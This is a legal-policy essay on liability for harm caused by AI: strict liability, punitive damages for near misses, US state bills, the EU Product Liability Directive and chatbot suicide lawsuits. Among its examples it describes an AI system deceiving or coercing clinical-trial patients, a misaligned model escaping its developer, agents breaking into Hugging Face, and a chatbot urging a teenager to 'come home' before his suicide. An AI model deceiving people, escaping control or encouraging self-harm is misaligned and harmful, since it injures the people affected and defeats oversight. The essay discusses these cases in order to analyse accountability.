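Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University in New York, would rather use existing tort law than a scheme Congress has to create, like the vaccine fund or the nuclear pool. His proposal covers frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* (Weil, 2024) argues that the companies that train and deploy these models should pay for the harm they cause even if they were careful. They should pay extra when a small accident reveals the risk of a much larger one, and they should have to carry more insurance the more dangerous their models could be.

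### Care and the level of activity

*Testimony of Professor Gabriel Weil Regarding House Bill No. 5224* (2025) argues that courts ask too narrow a question in negligence cases. In its example, an SUV driver runs over a pedestrian, and the court asks whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or a smaller car would have done. If a frontier model hurts someone, a court will similarly ask whether the developer skipped an established safety technique. It is unlikely to ask whether anyone should have released such a model at all, given how little researchers know about controlling it.

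Under American law, anyone who carries on an "abnormally dangerous" activity, such as blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger, must pay for the harm that results from its inherent danger. Such an activity is uncommon and creates a "foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm" even when everyone involved takes reasonable care. Weil would like courts to treat the training and deployment of unpredictable frontier models as abnormally dangerous, or legislatures to instruct them to.

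The economist Steven Shavell explained in 1980 why strict liability would change how much of a dangerous activity firms undertake. Suppose a developer could release a model in four markets. In each, reasonable precautions cost $2 million a year and leave $3 million of expected harm that no affordable precaution would prevent. The releases would earn the developer $10 million, $6 million, $4 million and $1 million.

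Under negligence, the developer takes the precautions and pays nothing for the remaining harm, so it releases the model in the three markets where it can earn more than $2 million. Under strict liability, it also pays for that harm. Each release then costs it $5 million, so it stays out of the market where it would earn $4 million. Staying out is the right decision if nobody else would benefit from the release, because the release would cost society more than it earned. The developer takes the same precautions under both rules, and only the number of releases differs.

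Shavell's argument also applies to victims. People who expect full compensation have less reason to limit their own exposure to a risk. This hardly matters for a pedestrian, or for someone whose bank account an AI agent empties, but it could matter for users, who choose what to ask a model and whether to act on the answer. Weil told Rhode Island's legislators that their bill was right to focus on people who had never opted in to the risk.

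Under strict liability, a victim must still prove causation. Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, supports strict liability, arguing that victims can't prove carelessness when a few laboratories hold the evidence about design, training and safety. Those laboratories also hold much of the evidence about causation. Someone injured by dynamite usually knows who set it off, but someone harmed by an AI agent may not know which model it ran on, or whether its behaviour came from its training or from somebody's instructions. If such questions account for most of the cost of a trial, strict liability will save less money than its supporters hope.

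### Firms that cannot pay

The case for strict liability also assumes that the firm can pay for the harm it causes. Suppose a safeguard costs $50 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $10 billion harm from 1 percent to 0.2 percent. It prevents $80 million of expected harm a year, so it is worth buying. But a firm with $1 billion in assets can't lose more than $1 billion. The safeguard would save the firm only 0.8 percent of that, or $8 million a year, so the firm would not buy it. Only a firm with more than $6.25 billion in assets would.

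This is the judgment-proof problem, which Shavell analysed in 1986. Negligence handles it slightly better. The safeguard would have prevented four accidents in five, so a court that decides on the balance of probabilities will hold a firm without it liable every time. A firm that has the safeguard pays nothing, even for the accidents that still happen. Buying it saves the firm the full 1 percent of its assets, so the purchase becomes worthwhile at $5 billion in assets. This advantage depends on courts being imprecise about causation. If they could identify the one accident in five that the safeguard would not have stopped, they would not hold the firm liable for it, and the threshold would go back up to $6.25 billion.

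Compulsory insurance could solve the problem for both kinds of liability. An insurer that covered the whole $10 billion would have to charge about $100 million a year without the safeguard and $20 million with it, so the firm would save $80 million in premiums by spending $50 million. Weil also likes insurance because a developer that underrates the danger would still have to persuade a more cautious company to sell it an affordable policy. But the insurer must be able to tell whether the safeguard works and be willing to risk $10 billion, whereas private insurers cover each American nuclear site for only $500 million.

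The other frontier firms could also cover what a bankrupt one can't pay, as Oxford Law Blogs (2025) proposes. Each would pay in proportion to its riskiness, unlike the reactor owners in the American nuclear pool. Regulators could estimate riskiness with a formula based on factors such as computing power and revenue from AI. But buying the $50 million safeguard would not lower a firm's share, because the safeguard changes neither the firm's computing power nor its revenue. The better hope is that its competitors would insist on the safeguard. They would owe $9 billion after the accident, so the safeguard saves them $72 million a year, which is more than it would cost them to buy it themselves.

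Even firms that could pay may not respond as these calculations assume. According to *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, the evidence suggests that managers tend to ignore extreme risks instead of investing to prevent them.

### Damages for near misses

Insurance doesn't help if a catastrophe destroys the courts or leaves nobody alive to sue. Weil would therefore make developers pay punitive damages after an earlier, smaller accident, to cover the risk of disasters that could have happened. Punitive damages are payments beyond the victim's loss, which courts normally use to punish malicious or reckless behaviour.

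In his example, a drug company has an AI system run a clinical trial of a risky drug. The system can't recruit enough patients honestly, so it deceives or coerces some into taking part, and several become seriously ill. Nobody intended this, and a system with larger ambitions might have behaved well until it could do something much worse. The patients' lawsuit lets the court award damages for the risk of that greater harm too.

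*How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives Weil's formula for what each plaintiff would receive:

S = N × (C<sub>P</sub> / C<sub>T</sub>) × (E<sub>P</sub> / E<sub>A</sub>)

N is the expected harm from the developer's conduct that no court could make the developer pay for. C<sub>P</sub> is the plaintiff's loss, and C<sub>T</sub> is the total harm for which people can claim. E<sub>P</sub> measures how far precautions against this kind of injury would also reduce the risk of catastrophe. If halving the injury also halves that risk, E<sub>P</sub> is 1, and if the risk falls by only 10 percent, E<sub>P</sub> is 0.2. E<sub>A</sub> is the average of E<sub>P</sub> over all the injuries.

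Suppose the system in the trial had a one in 1,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe, so that N is $1 billion. The patients lost $50 million in total, and one of them lost $500,000, or 1 percent of that. If her injury is typical, she receives $10 million in punitive damages. If precautions against her injury would have done half as much as average to prevent the catastrophe, she receives $5 million. Weil suggests in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that legislators could divert some of the money to a fund for AI safety.

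Weil imagines a system with a one in a million chance of causing human extinction. At $10 million a life, the value used in the clinic example, the deaths of eight billion people would be an $80 quadrillion loss, and a millionth of that is $80 billion. Damages of that size for a single near miss could bankrupt the developer and bring back the judgment-proof problem.

The method works only if near misses are much more common than catastrophes, so that developers' liability for catastrophic risk can be spread over many smaller payments. *Your AI Breaks It?* (Weil) estimates that with 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, punitive damages could cover harms up to 1,000 times as large as the maximum that insurers can bear. If that maximum is $10 billion, they could cover harms of up to $10 trillion. With only ten near misses per catastrophe, the limit would be $100 billion, and punitive damages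 probably wouldn't deter the worst risks. Nobody knows the real ratio. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) mentions the first known case of a misaligned model that escaped from the frontier company using it internally and caused mischief outside, but one case is not enough to estimate a rate.

Developers could also learn to prevent embarrassing small accidents without making catastrophe any less likely. The formula discourages this to some extent, because total punitive damages depend on N and do not fall when C<sub>T</sub> does. But a developer that eliminated every small accident would never be sued, and so would never pay for the catastrophic risk. Weil acknowledges this danger and would give more weight to injuries that are closely connected with the larger risk.

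Someone must also estimate N. Weil would ask specialist evaluators to consider each way the model might cause a catastrophe, and to estimate how likely the model is to have the necessary capabilities and, if it has them, how likely it is to cause the harm. Adding up the expected harms gives a lower bound, since the evaluators will miss some possibilities. They must also ignore the accident that led to the lawsuit and estimate what a reasonable person with the developer's information would have thought when the developer trained or released the model. This part of the proposal therefore brings back the kind of expert dispute that strict liability was supposed to avoid, on a harder subject. Insurance looks like the more practical half of the plan. Insurers would need similar estimates to set premiums, but they could make them once for each model, before anyone gets hurt, and revise them as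 the evidence improves.

Punitive damages would also need the bigger change in the law, which Weil expects legislatures would have to make. Courts require malice or recklessness, and he knows of no precedent for basing an award on injuries that never happened.

### What legislators have proposed

State legislators have so far taken up strict liability and left out the rest. Weil testified for a Rhode Island bill, H 5224, in February 2025. Committees held the bill and its Senate companion for further study, according to FastDemocracy's *HB 5224* (2025) and *SB 358* (2025). A new version, H 8052, followed in February 2026, and LegiPlex's *Rhode Island House Bill H8052* (2026) lists no action after its introduction. A similar New York bill from June 2025, A8833, went back to a committee in January 2026, according to BillTrack50's *NY A08833* (2025).

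New York State Senate's *Assembly Bill A8833* (2025) applies only to the largest models, those trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and at a cost of more than $100 million. Rhode Island's H 8052 has no such threshold and covers anyone who trains or fine-tunes an AI system.

H 8052, the Rhode Island General Assembly's *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2026), is much less simple than the phrase "strict liability" suggests. The developer's own care is irrelevant, but the AI system must have done something that would be negligent, an intentional tort or a crime if an adult human had done it. This puts the developer in roughly the position of an employer whose employee has done wrong. The victim must prove that the system "factually and proximately" caused the injury. The developer owes nothing if the system's conduct resulted from the negligence of its user,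 or of any firm that fine-tuned or otherwise modified it. A court may therefore have to examine how careful the user and those firms were before it can decide whether the developer is liable.

The 2026 version, H 8052, could also leave some victims worse off than they are now. Under the Rhode Island General Assembly's *H 5224* (2025), a developer could defend itself against strict liability by proving that its system had met the standard of care for humans doing the same job. H 8052 makes this an "absolute defense" to all liability, including under existing law. Suppose a medical model makes a mistake that a reasonable doctor might also make, but the developer knew of the fault and could have corrected it for $1,000. H 8052 would take away the plausible negligence claim that the patient has today.

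The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill that any state could adopt, declares frontier development abnormally dangerous. Developers would be strictly liable only for catastrophes, such as 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries or $1 billion of property damage. Victims could collect full damages from any frontier developer that contributed to the model (joint and several liability). That developer could then recover part of the money from the others according to how much each contributed to the harm. This order is sensible because victims get paid under a simple rule, and only the companies have to pay for the precise causal inquiry.

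The model bill exempts deployers, although victims can still sue them under other laws. It also voids any contract that requires anyone other than a frontier developer to indemnify a frontier developer. The Institute is concerned that developers use contracts to shift liability to small businesses that can't test or repair a model. Read literally, though, the clause would also void developers' liability insurance, because an insurer promises to indemnify the developer. A court would probably avoid that reading, but correcting the text would be better. Insurance is important here because the bill applies only to the kind of harm that a firm is least likely to be able to pay for. The bill does not require developers to carry insurance, and it has no special damages for near misses.

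### The case for negligence

Ketan Ramakrishnan of Yale Law School defends negligence as the main basis for liability, and his best argument concerns misuse. He imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns to break into a crypto wallet, and another that makes email so efficient that a criminal can infect many more computers. It would be absurd to make the developer pay in either case merely because its model was useful. A court applying negligence can ask whether the developer should have acted differently, whereas a completely general strict liability rule would make the developer pay regardless.

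The Rhode Island bill avoids this problem by excluding harm that users intend. The Future of Life Institute's bill doesn't, so a developer could owe billions if criminals used an ordinary coding tutor to prepare a huge attack. Weil sees some misuse as a reason for strict liability. He complains that a developer who took all the standard precautions would probably escape liability if someone bypassed them to run a massive internet scam, even if its engineers knew that the safeguards were weak. The two positions are compatible if courts distinguish dangerous abilities, which developers try to restrict, from ordinary ones that criminals also find useful. But drawing that line requires courts to judge what the developer should have done, which makes strict liability much less simple.

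Ramakrishnan also objects that developers don't receive all the benefits of what they build. In the earlier example, strict liability kept the developer out of a market where it would have earned $4 million at a total cost of $5 million. If the release would also have brought $2 million of benefits to people who pay nothing, perhaps by finding security flaws in software that everyone uses, staying out was a mistake. Weil argues that if AI is worth its risks, developers and their customers should be willing to cover the cost of liability, but this is true only of benefits that someone pays for. The government could subsidise the others, but it would need to identify them first. Negligence doesn't solve the problem either, since courts that ignore the level of activity would allow the release with or without the extra $2 million.

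A dispute about negligence can also produce information. To show that a developer was careless, lawyers demand its test results and internal messages. The findings can teach other developers what to do and damage the reputation of those that did badly. Under strict liability, a developer can simply pay without an inquiry into whether it was careless. Ramakrishnan counts this information among the considerations in choosing between negligence and strict liability. Its value depends on how many cases reach a public hearing, and settlements often keep the evidence private.

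He admits that liability can also discourage developers from looking for new dangers, because investigating one creates evidence for future plaintiffs. This is especially worrying when society depends on developers to discover the risks, so he calls for regulators or neutral experts who can check their work in advance. Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to liability standards for developers and deployers* (2026), a bill that keeps the reasonable-care standard, is meant to reward developers for looking. If a developer has documented its tests, reduced the risks it could foresee and disclosed them, the court presumes that its product was not defective unless the victim proves otherwise.

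Ramakrishnan would make negligence easier to prove when a model has obviously malfunctioned. If a chatbot encourages a child to commit suicide, for instance, the family could take the case to a jury without further evidence that the developer was careless. This would give victims much of the benefit of strict liability, but a developer that had been careful could still win.

Henderson (2026), in *Rethinking Robot Liability*, argues against strict liability for AI in general, because one rule makes little sense for both an AI-enabled treadmill and a much more dangerous AI demolition robot. Henderson also thinks that negligence and product liability can adapt to AI as they have to earlier technologies, and that no theory of tort justifies a separate system for AI alone. These are good objections to H 8052, which would cover the treadmill, but they have less force against Weil's own proposal,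 which would apply an old doctrine about dangerous activities to one more activity. Henderson accepts that potential catastrophes may call for special legislation.

Some people who take the risk of an AI catastrophe seriously oppose strict liability too. They point out that everyone could see the danger of dynamite and tigers before judges made their owners strictly liable, whereas experts still disagree about whether frontier AI could cause a catastrophe. They would prefer to write demanding safety duties into law and make developers prove they had met them. That would spare victims from proving carelessness and would probably meet less political resistance. But it would not cover harm a developer causes despite meeting those duties, which is the harm that worries Weil most.

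Strict liability gives a firm a reason to invest in safety, because a firm that pays for every accident saves money whenever it prevents one. Gilrein (2026), testifying against H 8052 for the technology industry group TechNet, made the common but mistaken objection that liability regardless of care "removes the incentive for investment in safety measures". The incentive does fail if the firm can't pay, but in the $1 billion example above, being seen in court as more careful would not make up for that.

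### When the operator should pay instead

These proposals all focus on the developer, but in the model by De Chiara and colleagues, the professional using the system should pay for harm as long as her checking is critical. A numerical example shows why this depends on the system's accuracy.

Suppose a physician is considering a treatment that would harm 200 of every 1,000 patients. An AI system that is right 70 percent of the time will approve the treatment for 560 of the 800 patients who can safely have it and for 60 of the 200 who can't. Of the patients approved, 9.7 percent will be harmed. A system that is right 90 percent of the time will approve it for 720 patients who can safely have it and 20 who can't, which lowers the share harmed to 2.7 percent. If harm to a patient is valued at $1 million, the expected loss per approved patient falls from about $97,000 to $27,000. A check that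 costs $40,000 could be worthwhile with the first system but not with the second, so there is no longer a reason to make the physician pay.

Because the physician also cares about her reputation, making the developer pay for the AI's mistakes can even lead her to avoid the system altogether. She may foresee that she won't bother to check its answers and that a bad outcome will still damage her name. Better human checking can also make the AI less accurate, presumably because the developer pays for fewer mistakes when physicians catch more of them.

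A compromise would make the developer pay only if the physician had checked the answer. In the model, this further narrows the situations in which the physician alone should be liable, mostly to those where her reputation hardly influences her decisions. A court would also have to establish whether she checked, which is easy if the software records it but difficult if checking means stopping to think.

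### The clinic's chatbot

Nobody at the clinic reads the chatbot's advice before the patient does, so the best reason for making the operator pay is missing. The clinic did write the instruction always to give a specific dose, however, and the fine-tuning firm supplied the leaflets with the wrong schedule. The proposals for strict liability would do surprisingly little for the family:

| Rule | When the family could use it |
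|---|---|
| The existing doctrine on abnormally dangerous activities | If a court accepts that frontier AI qualifies and that a wrong dose results from its inherent danger |
| Rhode Island's H 8052 | If neither the patient, the clinic nor the fine-tuning firm caused the advice by being negligent |
| New York's A8833 | Probably never, because the bill covers only people who were not using the model |
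| The Future of Life Institute's model bill | If the harm reaches the threshold for a catastrophe, for example because the developer's models killed 99 other people within a year |

To win against the developer under Rhode Island's bill, the family would have to show that the clinic and the fine-tuning firm had been careful. They would also want to sue both for carelessness in case that argument failed. The fine-tuning firm counts as a developer under the bill, but its failure to check the leaflets would release everyone, including the firm itself, from strict liability. The family would be left with an ordinary negligence claim.

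Punitive damages for a near miss would add almost nothing. Correcting a leaflet does not make an AI system less likely to deceive people or escape human control, so E<sub>P</sub> would be close to zero.

A broader rule that made the developer of the underlying model pay for any death its model causes would be far easier to use. The family could rely on the chat log and the medical evidence, and a large developer could afford the $10 million. Although the developer did not write the leaflets, it could refuse to supply firms that skip the $5,000 check. It could also demand an indemnity from the fine-tuning firm, unless the law contained the Future of Life Institute's ban on such contracts. The developer would then have to make sure itself that the check was done.

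## The European Union's presumptions of defect and causation

In Europe, the family of a patient killed by a chatbot's advice will soon have an easier claim against the companies that built the chatbot. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) makes manufacturers pay for injuries that their defective products cause, including software and AI, even if the manufacturers were careful. The victim must normally prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury. But if the victim can prove certain easier facts, the court presumes the defect, the causal link or both, unless the manufacturer shows otherwise.

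The directive covers products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. Older products stay under a 1985 directive, which did not mention software, unless someone changes them so much that they count as new. A directive takes effect through national laws, and the 27 member states have until 9 December to pass theirs. *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a late-summer survey by the law firm Reed Smith, found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve states had drafts, with Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands furthest along, and seven had taken first steps. Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no visible progress. Several states will probably be late, and victims there generally can't rely on the directive itself against a private company, although judges must read existing national law in line with it as far as they can.

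### Whom an injured person can sue

European laws open with recitals, which explain the law's purpose and guide judges without binding them. Under the recitals of the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), software is a product whether it runs on a phone or in the cloud, and a company that provides an AI system is its manufacturer. Any company that puts its name on a product also counts as a manufacturer, even if it built no part of it.

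The manufacturer of a finished product is liable for defects in any component that it built in or agreed to. The maker of a defective component is liable too, and the victim can collect the whole award from either of them. Someone who bought a medical device containing a faulty AI model can therefore sue the company named on the label without knowing which part failed.

If the manufacturer is outside the EU, as most developers of leading AI models are, the victim can also sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative in Europe. If there is neither, a company that stores and ships the product is liable. There is no such company to sue when the harm comes from a model that runs on American servers, but the EU's AI Act generally requires foreign developers of general-purpose models to appoint a representative. A shop that resold the product is liable only if it fails to name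 its supplier, or a manufacturer or importer in the EU, within a month.

A company that substantially modifies a product without the original manufacturer's involvement becomes the manufacturer of the new version. It can escape liability by proving that the defect was in a part it hadn't affected. People who publish open-source software outside any business are exempt, but a company that builds their code into a commercial product is liable for defects in it.

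The directive doesn't require any of these companies to carry insurance. If the liable firms are bankrupt, member states are allowed but not required to compensate victims from a fund, preferably one that doesn't use public money.

### What the victim has to establish

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider foreseeable uses, including some careless ones, and the effect of any ability the product has to learn after it is sold. Listing everything that might go wrong doesn't make a dangerous product safe in law. Under the recitals, a manufacturer is also responsible for unexpected behaviour if it designed a product that can develop such behaviour.

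The victim's first step is to ask the court to order the defendant to disclose the evidence it holds. The victim must present enough facts to make the claim plausible, and disclosure is limited to what is necessary and proportionate. The court can demand the evidence in an understandable form, and the defendant may have to compile new documents from its records. Judges can protect trade secrets, for instance by restricting who sees them. This is a big change for countries where parties traditionally had little access to each other's files.

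Then come the presumptions:

| What the victim establishes | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The defendant failed to disclose evidence as required | The product was defective |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | The product was defective |
| An obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the harm | The product was defective |
| The product was defective, and the harm is typical of that defect | The defect caused the harm |
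| Proof is excessively difficult even after disclosure, and a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

Without the first presumption, a manufacturer would benefit from failing to produce damaging test results. The second applies only when a product breaks a safety rule, for example by lacking legally required logging. Parliament and the member states have recently delayed a core part of the AI Act (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*), so for now the second presumption will help fewer victims of AI.

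The recitals give a glass bottle that explodes in normal use as an example of an obvious malfunction. The fourth presumption resembles an entry in the American vaccine table, except that judges decide which injuries are typical, mainly by looking at similar cases. There are not yet many such cases involving AI systems.

The last presumption is the most likely to matter for AI. The victim has to argue, but not prove, that proving the defect or the causal link would be excessively difficult, and doesn't have to explain how the system works. The victim then only has to show that the defect or the causal link is likely, whereas national courts often require a high degree of probability. The directive defines neither "excessive" nor "likely". Finland and Sweden have drafted laws with a less demanding threshold than "excessive". These may be illegal, because member states cannot be stricter or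 more lenient than the directive unless it allows them to be.

### How the manufacturer can respond

The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions. It might produce a log in which the chatbot gave the right dose, or medical evidence that the patient died of something else. It can also dispute that the case was excessively difficult to prove.

A manufacturer whose defective product caused harm can still avoid liability by proving certain defences. One is that the defect resulted from complying with a legal requirement. Another protects the maker of a component if the fault came from the design of the finished product or from its manufacturer's instructions.

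A manufacturer can usually avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the sale. This defence is mostly unavailable for software, because the product remains under the manufacturer's control as long as it can still send out updates. The manufacturer is liable for defects that come from an update, from continued learning or from the lack of an update needed for safety, although the directive doesn't oblige it to issue updates. If the owner ignored an update that would have prevented the harm, the court can reduce the award.

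The most contentious defence is the one for development risks, which covers defects that nobody could have discovered given the state of science. Courts apply this test using the most advanced knowledge available anywhere, regardless of what the company knew. If a developer hosts and updates its model, the relevant period probably continues after the launch, so the defence weakens as researchers learn more. Courts will also have to decide how to define the defect. A particular wrong answer may have been impossible to predict, but it is well known that language models sometimes invent facts. Developers will win many more cases if courts treat the particular answer as the defect than if they treat the general tendency as the defect. Member states can restrict the defence. Finland has long excluded it and will continue to do so, while Germany keeps it for nearly everything except genetically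 engineered products.

The manufacturer of a defective product is liable for the full damage even if someone else contributed to it, for example a hacker who exploited the security hole that made the product defective. Only the victim's own negligence can reduce the award, and no contract can limit what the victim may claim.

The directive is much more restrictive about which losses count. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property and private data. It excludes pure financial loss, discrimination, breaches of privacy, and damage to property used only for work, and companies can't claim at all. JPMorgan's decision to leave customers with the losses its agent causes prompted ActuIA's article *Agents IA* (2026). The article concludes that a business selling an AI agent under its own brand will be liable without fault if the agent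 injures someone, but not if it loses their money. Many of the most likely harms from AI agents are financial, and victims of these will still need to claim under a contract or national negligence law.

### Whether the presumptions improve accuracy

The usual argument for presuming a fact is that it saves the cost of proving it. The European presumptions might also help courts reach the right answer more often, because they make the party that has the evidence responsible for finding the cause.

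Suppose 100 people sue over injuries from an AI system, each for €1 million, and a defect in the system caused 60 of the injuries. None of the victims can see inside the system, so if the court demands full proof, all 100 lose and 60 of the decisions are wrong. If the court presumes causation and the manufacturer can't rebut the presumption in any case, all 100 win and 40 decisions are wrong. But if the manufacturer has logs that clear it in 30 of those 40 cases, it pays 70 claims and only ten decisions are wrong.

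The presumption also gives the manufacturer a good reason to build systems whose failures it can later explain. When victims bear the whole burden of proof, this manufacturer wins every case, so a detailed log can only hurt it. Once the court presumes causation, the log saves the manufacturer €30 million. In the 60 cases where the log confirms the defect, the manufacturer pays what it would have paid anyway. It may still worry about what a regulator would find in the same records.

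This works only for establishing whether the manufacturer's own defect caused the harm. A manufacturer gains nothing against the victim by proving that a user or another company also contributed, so it won't spend money finding out how much. The firms settle that later, when whichever one paid the victim tries to recover part of the money from the others under national law. The Future of Life Institute's model bill follows the same order.

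The party that has to rebut the presumption may also lack the evidence it needs. A developer sued over a chatbot's advice may never have seen the deployer's system prompt or the conversation. The directive gives each side access to the other's files but leaves access to third parties' files to national law. Sometimes nobody knows why a model did what it did. The manufacturer then can't rebut the presumption and pays all 100 claims, €40 million more than the harm it caused.

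The main objection comes from Bertolini (2025), a law professor. In *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability*, a study for the European Parliament, he warns that a court that grants the presumptions readily could hold a manufacturer liable when the victim had fully proved only the injury. He would accept such a severe rule if lawmakers had chosen it openly, because a company that knows it will always pay can insure itself and raise its prices. Under the directive, however, one judge may presume both defect and causation while another rejects the same claim on the same facts, which leaves victims unsure whether to sue and insurers unsure what to charge.

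The complaint about overpayment seems to me the weaker one, because the victim must still show that a defect or causal link is likely, and many injured people never sue. If the defect had injured another 40 people who did not sue, the €100 million would equal the total harm. The complaint about unpredictability is harder to answer, because the last presumption is what Kaplow calls a standard, and judges in 27 countries will work out its content case by case. Its meaning should become clearer over time, since member states must publish the final judgments of their higher courts and the Commission must collect them in a public database, but only after many people have paid for litigation.

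Bertolini also doubts that any of this will change how companies behave. He finds no evidence that product liability made European manufacturers invest more in safety, and credits safety regulation and reputation instead. But victims rarely used the 1985 directive, partly because suing under it cost so much. Manufacturers therefore seldom had to pay, so the directive's record is weak evidence of how they would behave if they expected to. Suing under the new directive may not be much cheaper, because victims still have to go to court to get the evidence they need.

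### The directive that the Commission withdrew

On 28 September 2022, alongside the product directive, the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault. It would have covered any kind of loss that national law compensates and applied to deployers as well as developers. For example, a woman rejected by a biased hiring system could have brought a claim under it, which she can't do under the product directive.

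The proposal divided causation into two links, one from the defendant's breach of duty to the AI system's output and the other from the output to the damage. The victim would have had to prove the second link. The court would have presumed the first if the victim showed that the defendant had broken a rule meant to prevent such damage and that the breach had probably influenced the output. The rejected applicant would have had to prove that the developer trained the system on data below the AI Act's quality standards and that the system's decision kept her from getting the job. She would not have had to explain how the bad data led to her rejection.

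The defendant could rebut the presumption of causation. For high-risk systems, the defendant could also prevent the presumption from applying by showing that the victim had enough evidence and expertise to prove causation without it. For other systems, the presumption applied only if the court considered causation excessively difficult to prove. If a defendant refused to disclose evidence about a high-risk system, the court presumed that the defendant had broken the rule in question, but not that the breach had caused the harm.

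Critics who wanted more protection for victims disliked this design because it still based liability on fault. Noto La Diega and Bezerra (2024), in *Can there be responsible AI without AI liability?*, argued that making proof easier isn't enough when language models behave unpredictably, and favoured strict liability. They have a point, since a developer can obey every rule and still release a model that harms someone, leaving no breach on which to base a presumption. The European Parliament's research service also wanted strict liability included, according to Agence Europe's *AI liability directive should be extended and include strict liability*.

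Bertolini adds that the link the victim must still prove is often the hard one. In his example, a partly automated car leaves the road and hits a parked vehicle. If the "AI system" is the whole car, it plainly caused the damage, and the owner of the parked vehicle has little left to prove. If the system is only the driving software, the owner must first establish whether the software or the driver was steering, which is most of what there is to prove. He would replace the proposal with strict liability for high-risk systems, with one operator liable to the victim and able to recover money from the other firms. He thought keeping the Commission's text unchanged would be even worse than dropping it.

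The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would drop the proposed AI Liability Directive and formally withdrew it on 6 October, on the grounds that governments were unlikely to agree, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, also argued that the directive would have led to different rules in different countries, as IPWatchdog's *EU Commission Confirms that SEP Regulation, AI Liability Directive are Officially Scrapped* (2025) reported. Axel Voss, the German conservative in charge of the file in Parliament, argued the opposite in Stieffatre's *Directive on AI liability still a long way from achieving unanimity*, pointing out that Europe already had 27 different liability laws, which the directive would bring closer together. The directive would have had both effects, because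 a shared presumption would have removed one difference between countries, but judges would have applied it on top of 27 different ideas of fault. In December 2025 Parliament's legal affairs committee decided not to challenge the withdrawal in court.

The argument returned in 2026 after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In a debate on 22 October, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament demanded new liability rules. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared AI to a phone charger, saying that everyone expects the manufacturer to pay if a charger explodes. She wants a law that also covers the development and testing of AI. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish conservative, replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook. *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026) reports that Commissioner Jozef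 Síkela blamed the withdrawal on reluctant governments and pointed to the AI Act and the new product directive. Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist who helped negotiate the AI Act, had already objected that the Act's fines punish companies without compensating anyone.

The charger is a poor example, because the product directive treats a chatbot that injures someone in much the same way. Hugging Face is a better one. As a company, it can't claim under the directive for any loss, and a model still in testing may not have reached the market. Even the 2022 proposal would have helped Hugging Face only if it could show that OpenAI had broken a relevant rule. Those who want to close this gap therefore need to go further than that proposal. Only the Commission can propose a new law, but the Socialists and the conservatives both belong to the majority that supports its president, Ursula von der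 Leyen.

### The clinic in Europe

Suppose the clinic is in Lithuania and launches its chatbot in 2027. The family goes to court with the chat log and a doctor's report that the patient died of an overdose. This evidence makes the claim plausible, so the court can order the defendants to disclose the training leaflets, the system prompt and their test results.

The family might not need these. A medical chatbot that recommends a daily dose of a weekly drug has obviously malfunctioned, and the family can show that the patient followed the advice and died. The court would therefore presume a defect, and the family would not have to find out whether the leaflets or the clinic's instruction had produced the answer.

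The fine-tuning firm is liable as the manufacturer of the medical model. If the chatbot carries the clinic's name, the clinic also counts as a manufacturer, and the family can recover full damages from either. The developer of the general-purpose model has a good defence if the fine-tuning firm worked on its own copy, because the defect arose later and outside the developer's control. If the firm used the developer's own fine-tuning service, the defence could fail because the developer may have consented to the change.

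The fine-tuning firm now has a reason to replay the conversation without the line "always give a specific dose". If the wrong schedule no longer appears, the firm can argue that the defect lay in how the clinic designed its product. If it still appears, the clinic can use the same test to recover from the firm what it paid. That risk should make it worthwhile for the firm to spend $5,000 checking its leaflets. However, European lawmakers wanted to encourage innovation, so they let a small software company agree with its customer in advance that the customer won't seek reimbursement. If the clinic signed such a clause, it bears the loss, and the firm has little reason to check anything, even though it could have prevented the death most cheaply.

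The defendants' best argument is that bad advice isn't a defective product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice rejected a claim against an Austrian newspaper that had mistakenly told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. The recitals of the new directive likewise exclude information, such as the content of an e-book. Bertolini raises a related doubt, because he thinks diagnostic software that misses a tumour performs badly but isn't unsafe.

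The family has decent answers to both. Unlike a newspaper, which prints the same text for everyone, the chatbot produced its answer by running software, which the directive expressly treats as a product. And while a missed tumour was there before the software was used, this patient would not have taken an overdose without the chatbot's advice. Still, the first cases of this kind will probably be about this point. If the family lost on it, they would have to prove under national law that the clinic or the fine-tuning firm had been careless and that the carelessness had produced the answer. The withdrawn directive would have allowed a court to presume the link between the carelessness and the answer.

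## Lawsuits over chatbots and suicide in the United States

American courts have no equivalent of the EU's new presumptions, so a family that blames a chatbot for a suicide must normally prove that the company was careless or its chatbot defective, and that this contributed to the death. Dozens of families and injured users have sued since 2024. Most of them rely at least partly on product liability, which courts developed for things like cars, power tools and medicines.

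### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, began using Character.AI, an app for chatting with invented characters, in April 2023. He became attached to a character based on a heroine from *Game of Thrones*. According to his mother, Megan Garcia, he withdrew to his bedroom and gave up basketball. In February 2024 his parents took away his phone. He found it five days later and exchanged a few messages with the character, which urged him to "come home" to it. He killed himself moments afterwards.

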